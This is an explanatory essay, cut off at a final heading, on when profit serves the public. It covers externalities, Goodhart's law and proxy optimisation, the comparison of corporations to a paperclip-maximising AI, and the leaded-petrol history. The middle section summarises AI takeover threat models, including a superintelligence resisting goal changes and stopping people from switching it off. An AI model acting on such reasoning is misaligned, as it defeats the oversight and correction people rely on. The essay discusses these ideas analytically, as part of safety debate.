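# Profit, Narrow Targets and Public Harm, With and Without AI

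## When profit serves the public and when it does not

Most goods and services in a market economy come from organisations that exist to make money for their owners. Economists since Adam Smith have asked when the pursuit of profit also raises social welfare, meaning how well off everyone affected is, including people who neither buy from a firm nor own it. The usual answer is that profit-seeking serves the public under certain conditions and can do harm where those conditions fail. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) came to the question later, through worry about machines that pursue a narrow goal too well, and some of them have pointed to the corporation as an existing example of this problem.

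People in this debate often conflate three claims. The first is that narrow profit incentives harm the public even when no AI is involved, which a historian could establish from cases. The second is that corporations resemble a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that would sacrifice everything else, including people, to make paperclips. This is a claim about how firms work, and it could be false even if firms did enormous damage, since a firm can do damage through carelessness and can stop when a court orders it to. The third is that AI enlarges the harm. To support it, someone has to compare the same incentive with and without the software, not just show that a firm used AI and that people suffered.

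### What the first welfare theorem needs

The formal argument for profit is the first welfare theorem. The theorem is that if no buyer or seller is big enough to move prices, buyers know what they are buying, and every cost and benefit has a price, then trade ends in a state where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which economists call Pareto efficient. Under those conditions, a product's price matches what one more unit is worth to buyers, and a firm's costs match what its labour and materials would be worth in other uses. A firm that makes a profit has therefore turned its inputs into something people value more.

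An efficient outcome can still be bad for most people. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, gives the example of a dictator who consumes everything except the minimum that keeps his slaves alive. This is efficient if no slave can gain without someone else losing. The efficiency theorem also assumes that people's own choices determine what is good for them. Hammond points out that most governments reject this assumption for narcotics and for children's schooling.

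When any of these conditions fails, higher profit can come with lower social welfare. Suppose an item costs 20 to make, and one buyer values it at 100 and another at 40. Competing sellers push the price down to about 20, so both buyers get the item and the total gain is 100. A sole seller who has to set one price makes the most profit, 80, by charging 100 and selling only to the first buyer. Compared with competition, profit rises from about zero to 80, while the total gain falls from 100 to 80.

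JoVE, a publisher of teaching videos, illustrates the other two conditions with an apple orchard. A seller who passes off ordinary apples as organic gets buyers to overpay, and so profits without having to supply better fruit. A grower whose pesticide harms the orange grove next door pays for the pesticide but not for the damaged oranges. That damage is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price. The profit-welfare gap is the difference between what raises a firm's profit and what raises social welfare, and a failure of any of the three conditions creates it.

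### A plant and a filter

Each year, a hypothetical plant earns 10 million and does 15 million of damage to people downwind. A filter that would stop the damage would cost 4 million a year. The figures below are in millions.

| | Profit with no charge for damage | Profit if the firm pays for damage | Firm and neighbours together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| Filter | 6 | 6 | 6 |

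A firm that pays nothing for the damage skips the filter, because it makes 10 million without it and 6 million with it. If a regulator charges the firm the full 15 million for the damage, it would lose 5 million without the filter, so it buys one. The charge makes the firm's profit or loss match the combined result for the firm and its neighbours. Economists call this a Pigou price. Hammond describes it as a price per unit of harm equal to the sum of the marginal damages to everyone in the economy. He applies the same reasoning to benefits that spill over to outsiders, for which the price is negative, meaning the firm receives a payment. Without that payment, profit-seeking firms will tend to do too little of what produces those benefits.

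A charge of this kind does not abolish pollution. If the damage were only 3 million, the firm would pay the charge and keep polluting, because it would be left with 7 million rather than 6 million. On these figures that would be the better result, at least if the money reached the neighbours. The charge also has to be likely enough to make the filter worth buying. A firm that sees a one-in-five chance of having to pay the 15 million expects to lose 3 million, less than the filter costs, so it does not buy one. It buys the filter only when it puts the chance above 4/15, or about 27 per cent. Somebody also has to know that the damage is 15 million. Hammond lists limited information among the obstacles that are more troublesome than externalities on their own.

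### How much goes unpriced

The unpriced effects of business include very large benefits. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the social value of their innovations. Most of the rest goes to customers through lower prices and better products. At that rate, an innovator who makes $1 million leaves other people about $49 million better off, which is strong evidence against the view that profit is mainly a way of taking from the public.

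Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer (2025), in *What might disclosure rules reveal about corporate carbon damages?*, compared the climate damage caused by roughly 15,000 listed companies with their operating profits. They multiplied each company's direct greenhouse gas emissions by the social cost of carbon, which is the money value of the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. At $190 a ton, the damage averaged about 44 per cent of operating profit and 3.1 per cent of revenue.

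A minority of firms with outsized damages pull up the 44 per cent average, and four industries (utilities, materials, energy and transportation) account for 89 per cent of the total. The average is also proportional to the price per ton, so the $51 that the Obama administration used would lower it to about 12 per cent, and $250, the highest value that Greenstone and colleagues considered, would raise it to about 58. Most companies do not report their emissions, so the data firm S&P Trucost estimated the vast majority of the emissions figures. Companies that do report rarely have an outsider check their numbers.

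The spread within industries is more telling for the plant example. In diesel rail, a fairly uniform business, damages equal 31 per cent of profit for a firm at the 90th percentile and 14.7 per cent for one at the 10th. Greenstone and colleagues calculate that if every firm above its industry's median came down to the median, direct emissions would fall by 70 per cent. This suggests that some firms are leaving out filters that their competitors have found affordable. However, the calculation does not include what the change would cost, and firms in one industry may make rather different things.

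The 44 per cent figure is not a measure of guilt either, because the data cannot be used to split responsibility between the firms that make a product and the people who buy it, as Greenstone and colleagues acknowledge. The economist Paul Romer illustrated this with his own house move (Associated Press, 2023). The emissions from the removal van count against the moving company, but the emissions from driving his books over himself do not. If people used the figures to put the moving company out of business, he would drive everything himself and total emissions would be no lower.

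Subtracting one estimate from the other would be a mistake, because Nordhaus counted the extra profits that come from innovation, whereas the carbon figure uses all operating profit and covers one kind of harm out of many. Estimates like his also rest on productivity statistics, which do not deduct pollution. Together, the two estimates do rule out a general verdict on profit, since the profit motive produces both large benefits and large costs that prices leave out. Whether the benefits or the costs are larger depends on the industry and on what the law makes firms pay for.

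### Friedman's defence and a reply from inside it

The best-known defence of profit-seeking leaves government to deal with damage like the plant's. In *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) argues that a corporate executive works for the company's owners and must do what they want, which is generally to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. An executive who spends more on cutting pollution than the law requires or the firm's interest justifies is spending other people's money. In effect, he taxes shareholders, customers or employees and decides how to use the proceeds, without having been elected to do either.

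Friedman also objects that running a company well does not make somebody an expert on inflation or poverty, so the executive may not know which sacrifice would help. He may not be able to keep making such sacrifices either, because shareholders can fire him and customers can go to a less scrupulous rival. In the plant example, Friedman's argument implies that a manager who buys the filter on his own authority takes 4 million from the owners, and that the legislature should impose the charge if the public wants clean air.

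How well profit serves the public depends on the rules. Friedman's closing formula requires firms to stay within them by engaging in "open and free competition without deception or fraud", which covers two conditions of the welfare theorem, competition and honest information. He leaves the pricing of damage to politics. He replied to readers who found politics too slow that they had failed to persuade a majority and were trying to get their way undemocratically. That answer is fair when the people harmed can vote, but much weaker when they live in another country or have not been born yet, or when the firm has helped to write the rules.

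In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) accept Friedman's premise that managers should serve the owners, and ask what the owners want. Shareholders are ordinary people, and some spend their own money on electric cars or free-range chicken. Hart and Zingales suggest that a person who would spend $100 to reduce pollution by $120 would want her company to do the same.

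Friedman would probably say that a company should make money and let its shareholders spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales agree when making money and doing good can be separated, as with charity, where a company's donation achieves nothing that a shareholder's own would not. But often the same decision produces both the profit and the harm, and shareholders cannot undo the harm afterwards. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Giving shareholders the profit to spend on gun control may well do less good than not selling the magazines.

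Their model gives each shareholder a weight λ between 0 and 1, which is how much she counts damage to strangers against money for herself. She takes responsibility only for the portion of the damage that matches her shareholding, so the size of her stake drops out. She votes for the clean option when

λ > (profit if dirty − profit if clean) / damage.

For the plant this is (10 − 6)/15, or about 0.27. An owner who gives her neighbours' losses a little over a quarter of the weight of her own would vote for the filter. A purely selfish firm would install it once the chance of being made to pay reached the same 0.27, so a modest amount of conscience among the owners has the same effect as a modest amount of enforcement.

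Companies with decent shareholders can still end up polluting through what Hart and Zingales call amoral drift. Suppose the plant's owners intend to buy the filter, which makes the company worth 6 million instead of 10 million. A bidder that cares only about money offers 8 million for all the shares and announces that, if it gains control, it will force out the remaining shareholders at a price that values the company at 7 million. Each small shareholder knows that her own decision will almost certainly not affect the outcome. If the bid succeeds, she gets more by selling than by being forced out. If it fails, she can buy her shares back for less than she sold them for, since the company is then worth 6 million. Everybody therefore sells, and the bidder drops the filter, having paid 8 million for a company now worth 10 million. No bidder makes the opposite trade, because it would have to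 pay 10 million for a dirty plant that would be worth only 6 million once it was clean.

Hart and Zingales acknowledge that American courts and takeover defences have since closed most of this route. They think the drift persists to the extent that directors and fund managers believe, wrongly in their view, that the law requires them to maximise financial returns. Martin Shkreli, then chief executive of the drug company Turing, cited such a duty when Turing declined to lower the price of Daraprim after raising it fifty-fold.

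Hart and Zingales propose letting shareholders vote on company policy. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* notes that this also meets Friedman's worry about managers who pursue pet causes with other people's money, since the owners would choose the cause. But votes do nothing where most owners care little about outsiders. They may also fail where a clean firm competes with a dirty rival that has lower costs. If the clean firm loses all its customers to that rival, the pollution happens anyway and perhaps gets worse. Hart and Zingales raise this case but do not resolve it.

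### Profit and sales figures as proxies

If Hart and Zingales are right, profit is a proxy, a countable measure that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure, in this case whatever shareholders care about, including money. Firms use many more proxies internally, such as sales per employee or calls per hour, because owners cannot watch everything managers do and managers cannot watch everything staff do. This is the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when you cannot observe all they do. In economists' multitask model, rewarding the countable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest.

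The target-purpose gap is the difference between what an organisation rewards internally and what its owners or founders want from it. It is easy to confuse with the profit-welfare gap, but the two usually harm different people. Sales staff who book orders that customers later cancel hit their target but harm the owners. The plant that skips its filter harms its neighbours, though it may be doing exactly what its owners want. If the owners would have voted for the filter, however, the plant has both gaps, and better instructions from the owners would close both.

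Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people are rewarded for raising it. Goodhart's 1975 wording was about statistical regularities that collapse when someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens.

- **Regressional.** The measure equals the goal plus noise, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks good luck. If skill and luck vary equally among sales staff (and follow normal distributions), a person who sells 10 units above average is on expectation only 5 units above average in skill. No choice of measure avoids this as long as the measure is inexact.
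- **Extremal.** The measure tracks the goal in the ordinary range and loses it at the extremes. An anemometer may read too low in winds beyond its design limits, so its readings stop predicting storm damage just when the damage is greatest.
- **Causal.** Acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who trains pupils in exam technique raises their scores on a test, and those scores then say less about how the pupils would do on other tests.
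- **Adversarial.** Other people, with aims of their own, exploit the measure. The stock example, which may be legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

Staff who game a sales target fall under the last heading, and a regulator who relies on a firm's own figures has the same problem from outside the firm.

Proxies can still be useful. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* observes that people use them because the real goal is often too complicated to measure, and deciding by step count may be better than making no decision about health at all. The paper asks when maximising a proxy does harm, and builds on a theorem that the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020. In their model, resources are limited and the proxy covers only some of the things that matter. Maximising the proxy then drives everything it omits down to the lowest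 possible level, because any resources still going to the omitted things could raise the proxy further.

Whether that is a disaster depends on the starting point. In Neth's toy example, the true value of a situation is happiness plus beauty, only happiness is measurable, and each extra unit of either good doubles the total resources needed for that good. A society that starts with 3 of each, for a total of 6, and then maximises happiness ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so it is worse off. A society that starts with 2 of each ends at the same point but is slightly better off than before. Neth concludes that maximising a proxy will eventually leave things worse than at the start if some unmeasured good is present from the beginning and matters so much that no amount of the measured good could make up for losing all of it. The result does not show how soon the damage comes.

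Clean air is the unmeasured thing in the plant's accounts, and the 15 million charge works by bringing it into the measure.

In both papers, the harm depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard someone searches the available options for those that score best on the measure. Neth writes that proxies may be fine "if you don't optimize too hard". Manheim and Garrabrant think the problem is especially serious for AI because AI makes the search more powerful. Neth agrees and adds that a system used across the whole world spreads the failure of one bad proxy much further than a single person could. These are inferences from a model, not measurements from real firms.

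Neth finds it most plausible to optimize a proxy only until outcomes start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. This safeguard requires someone to notice when outcomes worsen, which is hard when the harm is delayed or has several causes, and to be willing to act on it. Owners have a reason to watch for a gap between a target and its purpose because the gap costs them money. But when the loss falls on people downwind of a firm's pollution, the firm's accounts keep improving, so the signal to stop has to come from outside.

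## The comparison between corporations and a paperclip maximiser

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about a system that no outsider can stop the way a court or regulator can stop a firm. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Its well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing its goals, and its top goal becomes making paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

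### What Bostrom meant to show

The machine in this story resists any attempt to change its goal, and Bostrom thought this resistance followed from having a goal at all. A system with one clear top goal judges every option by that goal, including the option of changing it. If its goal is to make paperclips, it can predict that a kinder version of itself would make fewer, so it has a reason to prevent the change. By the same argument, a superintelligence that started out friendly would stay friendly. Bostrom thought superintelligence could help to end disease and poverty, and he favoured developing it as soon as possible, with great care over its initial goals.

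Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine clever enough to take over the world could therefore recognise that nobody wants so many paperclips and still make them. It could predict exactly how people would feel about the factories, and use the prediction to keep them from interfering. There may be moral truths that would move anyone who fully grasped them, but Bostrom replies that a machine might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

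Paperclips stand in for almost any goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that a wide range of final goals would give a system reasons to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying in existence and protecting its goals from alteration. Neither this thesis nor his orthogonality thesis gives a probability. Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, and Bostrom adds only that simple goals like counting grains of sand would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values.

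### Four versions of the comparison

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) argues that people already share the world with artificial agents. A leading AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. A corporation fits the definition, since it gathers information, stores knowledge in databases and in its employees' heads, makes plans and carries them out. Kuipers also thinks a large corporation is distinct from even its most powerful members, because Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985.

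People who harm others often feel shame or guilt, but Kuipers doubts that a corporation is conscious and concludes that it has no conscience of its own. Competition favours the corporations that are best at accumulating and protecting wealth. In his dystopia, people resemble dairy cows, which are in no danger of extinction but live on another species' terms. He considers the risk of a robot takeover very small. He wants corporations to have responsibilities that match their rights, and he thinks this is achievable.

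Charles Stross, a science fiction writer, described corporations as "very old, very slow" AIs in a December 2017 talk, *Dude, you broke the Future!* A carmaker's overt goal is to make cars, but like every company, it also has the implicit goal of bringing in revenue, because a company without revenue goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. It usually does this by selling cars, but sometimes it reshapes its surroundings instead, for example by lobbying for laws that favour cars over buses and trams. Stross counts the roughly 1.25 million road deaths each year as a side effect of the car industry and the businesses around it. Those deaths include drivers who knew the risk when they bought their cars, so only some of them are an externality.

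Stross credits regulation with seat belts and crumple zones, but he sees two weaknesses in it. Companies capture their regulators, who often come from the industry because few other people understand it. The law is also slow. European rules on website cookies took effect in 2011, when sites already had other ways to track visitors, and the European Court of Justice ruled that Uber was a taxi service eight years after the company was founded. Stross expects the law to lag further behind software than it does behind companies. He uses the history of corporations to predict what AI will do, though he dismisses the idea of self-improving, humanlike AI as something close to a religion.

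In the same month, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), applied the comparison to the people who worry about AI. Chiang begins with Elon Musk's story of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. He suggests that technologists find this plausible because it resembles the companies they know, which grow as fast as they can, destroy their competitors and ignore the damage. The strawberry picker lacks what Chiang calls insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. The people who run corporations presumably have this ability, but capitalism does not reward them for using it. Boing Boing (2017) published a similar argument, that business leaders project onto computers their fear of companies they control only in name.

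Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook that Kuipers relies on, makes the comparison in a Financial Times column that the NZ Herald reprinted. He asks readers to think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system with human components and a fixed objective of maximising profit, which has "outwitted the rest of the human race". The claim about outwitting people seems overstated, since much of the industry's success comes from customers who want heat and transport. But Russell uses the comparison to illustrate a design mistake in shareholder capitalism, which gave companies an objective that leaves out things people care about, such as the environment. He thinks AI developers are about to repeat the mistake, and would rather build systems that keep checking with people about what they want.

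Russell thinks that AI is dangerous, Kuipers thinks that the danger from robots is very small, and Chiang thinks that fear of AI is mostly about something else. All three start from much the same picture of the corporation, so that picture cannot settle their disagreement.

### Whether corporations maximise profit

The comparison is partly about goals. A paperclip maximiser has a single goal, which it never trades off against anything else. A company would resemble it more closely if the law required directors to put profit first.

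People who believe the law does this often quote *Dodge v. Ford*, a 1919 decision of the Michigan Supreme Court. The court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and that directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not replace it. In 2010 a Delaware court took a similar view in *eBay v. Newmark*. It found that the founders of the classified-advertising site Craigslist had breached their duty to eBay, a shareholder, by protecting the company's culture rather than shareholder value.

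Directors still have wide discretion, as Kuipers explains. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that a board is acting in the company's best interests, and whoever sues has to show that it was not. The Delaware Supreme Court narrowed this protection for boards that fight a takeover. In *Unocal* (1985), it required such a board to show that the bid was a threat and that its response was reasonable, but let the board consider the effects on creditors, customers, employees and the community as well as shareholders. In *Revlon*, a year later, the court held that once a sale is inevitable, the board's job is to get shareholders the highest price.

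Kuipers concludes that the directors of a going concern may consider other people's interests if they can justify this by the long-term value to shareholders. For instance, a company with large holdings of farmland or coastal property could defend spending heavily on climate change.

On this reading, the directors of the plant in the earlier example could buy the 4 million filter and argue that it would prevent lawsuits or keep customers loyal, and a court would probably defer to them. Their case would be weaker if they announced that the filter would never pay for itself and that they were buying it for the neighbours' sake. So the law favours profit but doesn't enforce it very strictly. Competitors and hostile bidders may well put more pressure on directors to pursue profit than judges do, as the takeover in Hart and Zingales's model shows.

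Managers also have goals of their own. Some pass up profitable schemes for fear of personal liability, and others out of laziness. Stross, who compares companies to paperclip maximisers, acknowledges that real companies have several agendas at once, including the wishes of whoever is currently in charge. It seems fairest to treat profit as a strong influence on companies, which outsiders can strengthen or weaken through taxes, liability, ownership or shareholder votes. Companies often lobby against such changes, a mild version of the resistance Bostrom described, but they also lose quite often and then mostly comply.

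### Speed, copies, rivals and staff

Even a company that cared only about profit would lack most of what makes the imagined machine dangerous. Bostrom said in 2003 that corporations are not superintelligences, because they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects and perform worse than individuals in many fields. The most detailed reply to the comparison is Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an online encyclopaedia entry generally attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk.

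Yudkowsky grants that corporations are superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. Other work can't be divided this way. If Microsoft had needed to win at Go in 2010, it could have picked its strongest player but not played much above that player's level. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against the rest of the world, played over the internet.

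Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment (making an AI system pursue what people intend rather than a flawed substitute), put rough numbers on this. In his example, the quality of one person's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds fall between 80 and 120. A company asks many people for an idea and uses the best one. If the ideas are independent, the best of two averages about 111, the best of 100 about 150, and the best of 1,000 about 165. Miles read lower averages from his simulation, about 125 for 100 people and 135 for 1,000, but these do not fit the standard deviation he assumed. His point still holds with the corrected figures, because going from 100 people to 1,000 adds only about 15 points.

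Real companies do worse than this, since colleagues tend to think alike and somebody has to recognise the best idea. Miles's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. A commentator thought the move was a mistake, but it more or less won the game. A committee of good players would probably have rejected it.

A company can do a huge amount of work in a week, but it cannot react faster than the people in it, and it usually reacts much more slowly. Miles compares this to posting a disk, which moves a lot of data but takes days to deliver any of it. He thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control companies at all. Software could act faster than people or companies can respond.

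A company can do little to improve its own mind, because that mind consists almost entirely of human brains. It can reorganise, but Yudkowsky observes that this tends to bog the company down in bureaucracy. An AI system might be able to rewrite the algorithms it thinks with, then use the improved version to make further improvements.

Corporations and AI systems also grow differently. A company that wants more brainpower has to hire people, who can share their thoughts only by talking and writing, and who have interests of their own. Yudkowsky gives the example of a corporation that has a rival's chief executive assassinated. The corporation would get much of the benefit, but the people who arranged the killing would risk prison. An AI system with more computing power could run more copies of itself, which might share a single goal and cooperate perfectly.

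Every corporation also has to deal with other corporations, governments and the public, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff. An AI project two months ahead of its nearest competitor might not face comparable opposition. If its system improved quickly enough, that lead could become impossible to close.

Lastly, a corporation needs its staff, whereas a paperclip maximiser has no employees who might object. Yudkowsky says that some corporations, such as tobacco companies, have at times behaved psychopathically towards the outside world, but that even they consist of people who might balk if the company tried to turn them into paperclips.

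Some of these differences are less certain than others. Self-improvement and an unbeatable lead depend on how much ability an AI system could gain by working on itself, which Yudkowsky leaves open, and perfect cooperation between copies is also an assumption. The point about speed relies on much weaker assumptions, and Stross himself warns that the law will cope even worse with true AIs than with companies. The point about staff is narrower than it looks, because employees have strong reason to refuse a plan that would kill them but much less reason to refuse one that shortens the lives of strangers, as when tobacco companies kept finding people to sell cigarettes.

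### From corporations to AI

An AI system would repeat the polluting plant's failure only if its goal, like the plant's accounts, left out something that matters. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose goal was to serve humanity. Corporations have done a great deal of damage, but that does not show that AI will too, because we cannot learn from corporations how likely developers are to get the goal wrong.

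The comparison is more useful against the objection that a clever system would understand what people value and act on it. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, points out that Facebook's employees know that users enjoy meaningful relationships offline, yet the company has no incentive to act on this. The employees presumably care about their users to some extent but respond to other incentives, whereas Bostrom's machine never cared. Even so, companies often fail to act on what their employees understand, and anyone who expects understanding to be enough in a machine has to explain why.

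Miles describes people who draw the opposite conclusion, that misaligned AI is nothing to worry about. They reason that corporations are misaligned superintelligences and have helped to make humanity much richer with fairly minor side effects. Yudkowsky calls this the fallacy of "precedented therefore harmless". People have lived with corporations because corporations are slow, have rivals, depend on staff who might refuse, and answer to lawmakers who can change their incentives. An AI system might lack any of these limits.

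Speed alone could make a large difference. If a regulator takes two years to notice the plant and start charging for its damage, the neighbours lose 30 million in the meantime. If software let the owner run ten such plants from the first day, they would lose 300 million before the same regulator acted. But the record of corporations is a reasonable guide to an AI system that works at a human pace, under supervision and among rivals of similar ability, because it would face much the same checks as a company. Miles is most interested in people who ask what the control of corporations can teach about the control of AI, and their question makes sense as long as they check which of the limits still apply.

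The third inference is that corporations are the real danger and AI is a distraction. Chiang comes close to this when he writes that people need to worry about Google's dominance of online business, not about DeepMind, its AI research division. Alexander objects that a resemblance between corporations and AI cannot show that AI is harmless. He imagines someone who notices that fusion power plants would resemble stars, declares that stars are the real fusion power plants, and concludes that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant. If anything, a paperclip maximiser should be more believable if corporations really work in a similar way.

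Alexander also distrusts the claim that technologists are projecting their own faults onto machines, because a determined critic can find a resemblance between almost any belief and the faults of the people who hold it. He also argues that the worry began outside Silicon Valley, with Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time. He adds that the misconduct of Hollywood celebrities who campaign about global warming has no bearing on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet.

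Several of Alexander's readers replied that he had missed the point. One, komponisto, wrote that Chiang's argument amounts to saying that capitalism is dangerous for the reasons technology billionaires think AI is dangerous. That argument can hold even if AI is dangerous too. This is a fair account of most of the essay, which Chiang ends by asking companies to reconsider how they practise capitalism. It also fits his later remark, quoted in NDIAS's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it against us.

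The defence by Alexander's readers is right, but it does not cover two of Chiang's claims about AI, and Alexander is right about those. Chiang says that the sincerity of the people who fear AI does not mean the threat is real. He also argues that superintelligence is so vague an idea that one could just as well imagine a mathematician who spends all its time proving theorems. Instrumental convergence answers the second claim, because a machine whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

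Showing that AI is a distraction would require a separate argument that the risk from it is small. Kuipers states that the risk is very small but gives little support for this. Stross saw little evidence in 2017 that humanlike, self-directed AI was coming soon, and Chiang noted that AI was still a long way from a robot that could walk into a kitchen and scramble some eggs. Stross and Chiang were judging the technology of the time, and their judgements do not depend on the comparison with corporations.

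Another of Alexander's readers, yodelyak, doubts that the two dangers compete for attention, because the organisations most likely to build very powerful AI are corporations that want money. Worries about capitalism are therefore part of the worry about AI. Miles excluded this possibility for simplicity by assuming that corporations do not use AI, since otherwise one side of the comparison would include the other.

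Kuipers imagined a corporation, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or even shareholders. Stross noted that companies keep a person in a job only until software can do it more efficiently. A company that replaced its staff with software would react faster and, unless the developers had trained the software to refuse harmful orders, would have fewer members who might refuse them. It would still pursue profit, but with less of the slowness and reluctance that have so far made companies easier to stop than a paperclip maximiser.

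## Leaded petrol: profit from a product that poisoned third parties

American regulators took 50 years to start limiting the lead in petrol, even though companies may be easier to stop than a paperclip maximiser. Refiners added lead to keep fuel from igniting too early, which causes a noise called knock, wastes power and damages the engine. The lead came out of the exhaust, and people breathed it in or swallowed it with dust and food, whether or not they owned a car.

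### A cheap additive and its rivals

On 9 December 1921, Thomas Midgley's team at a General Motors (GM) laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engine knock. According to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), the team already had other additives that worked, and lead was not the best of them technically. But treating a gallon with lead cost only a penny. In 1923 Midgley calculated that leaded petrol could capture a fifth of the market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

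One rival was ethanol (ethyl alcohol), which also prevented knock when blended with petrol and which racing drivers already burned in high-compression engines. Anyone could distil and sell ethanol, so no company could expect to control its market, but the use of tetraethyl lead in petrol was patented. In 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, under a brand name that left out the word "lead" and was easy to confuse with ethyl alcohol.

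Midgley told a meeting of chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only known material that would prevent engine knock. At another meeting a month later, Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, acknowledged that alcohols and some other fuels also allowed high compression without knock, but said that the industry could not achieve this in the great volume of ordinary petrol. Kovarik calls the claim that there was no alternative false, and Midgley's version of it was. Kettering's version is harder to judge, because nobody at his meeting asked him why the industry couldn't do it. Lead was still the cheapest way to prevent knock 60 years later, so part of the profit came from a real saving in fuel costs.

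### Deaths at the plants

*A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes a letter of October 1922 in which a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from leaded petrol would probably hang low over busy streets. One official wanted experiments, but another objected that they might take a year and recommended relying on data from industry. When the Surgeon General, who ran the service, asked the chemical company DuPont about the danger, Midgley replied that the question had received serious thought but that "no actual experimental data has been taken". Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

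In October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent, and several were put in straitjackets. Rosner and Markowitz count five dead and 35 seriously ill out of 49 workers. Kovarik counts seven dead and 33 in hospital, plus at least 12 more deaths at a DuPont plant and in Dayton. Midgley had taken a long holiday in Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning, but he blamed careless workers and washed his hands in pure tetraethyl lead in front of reporters.

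### Kehoe and the burden of proof

New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded petrol after the deaths. The companies defended it with a GM-funded study in which the US Bureau of Mines exposed animals to exhaust fumes. The first contract, in 1923, left the bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. In June 1924 GM obtained the right to comment on drafts, and two months later Ethyl asked for and got the right to approve them. The bureau released its findings the day after the last Bayway victim died, and described the danger of lead building up in the streets as "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, one of the country's leading authorities on lead, was among the scientists who objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate.

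The Surgeon General called a conference for 20 May 1925 and told attendees that no federal law would let his service control the trade in tetraethyl lead, even if the substance proved harmful. Robert Kehoe, a physician whom Kettering had hired a year earlier, promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol as soon as anyone showed an actual hazard. Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinion". The medical director of a New York hospital proposed instead that leaded petrol should stay off the market until someone had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous.

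*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) draws on Alan Loeb's work to explain why Kehoe's rule suited Ethyl so well. Under the rule, the public bore the risk that lead was harmful while the company went on selling it. If lead was harmless, the company would have been right to do so, and if it was harmful, the company could keep selling it until that was proved, which would take a long time.

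Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of seven experts investigated at public expense. In about seven months, the committee examined 252 people, mostly drivers and garage workers, some of whom handled leaded petrol and some of whom did not. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer and wider use might cause less obvious diseases, and urged Congress to pay for more research. The Public Health Service instead took Kehoe's advice to leave further studies to the industry. Ethyl adopted the committee's safety measures for handling the additive, but nobody did anything about lead in the streets. The deaths at Bayway had closed a plant and led several governments to ban the product, but it cost Ethyl nothing when a child absorbed lead from the pavement and nobody noticed.

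The lead industry built Kehoe a laboratory, financed most of his research and paid his salary, except for one dollar a year from the University of Cincinnati. He was also Ethyl's medical director. Kehoe wrote that his laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead for workers and the public. A company that controls the research can lower its chance of having to pay for the damage, so, like the owner of the polluting plant, it has less reason to prevent that damage. By the early 1970s, American cars were emitting over 270,000 tons of lead a year.

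### Patterson, Needleman and the law

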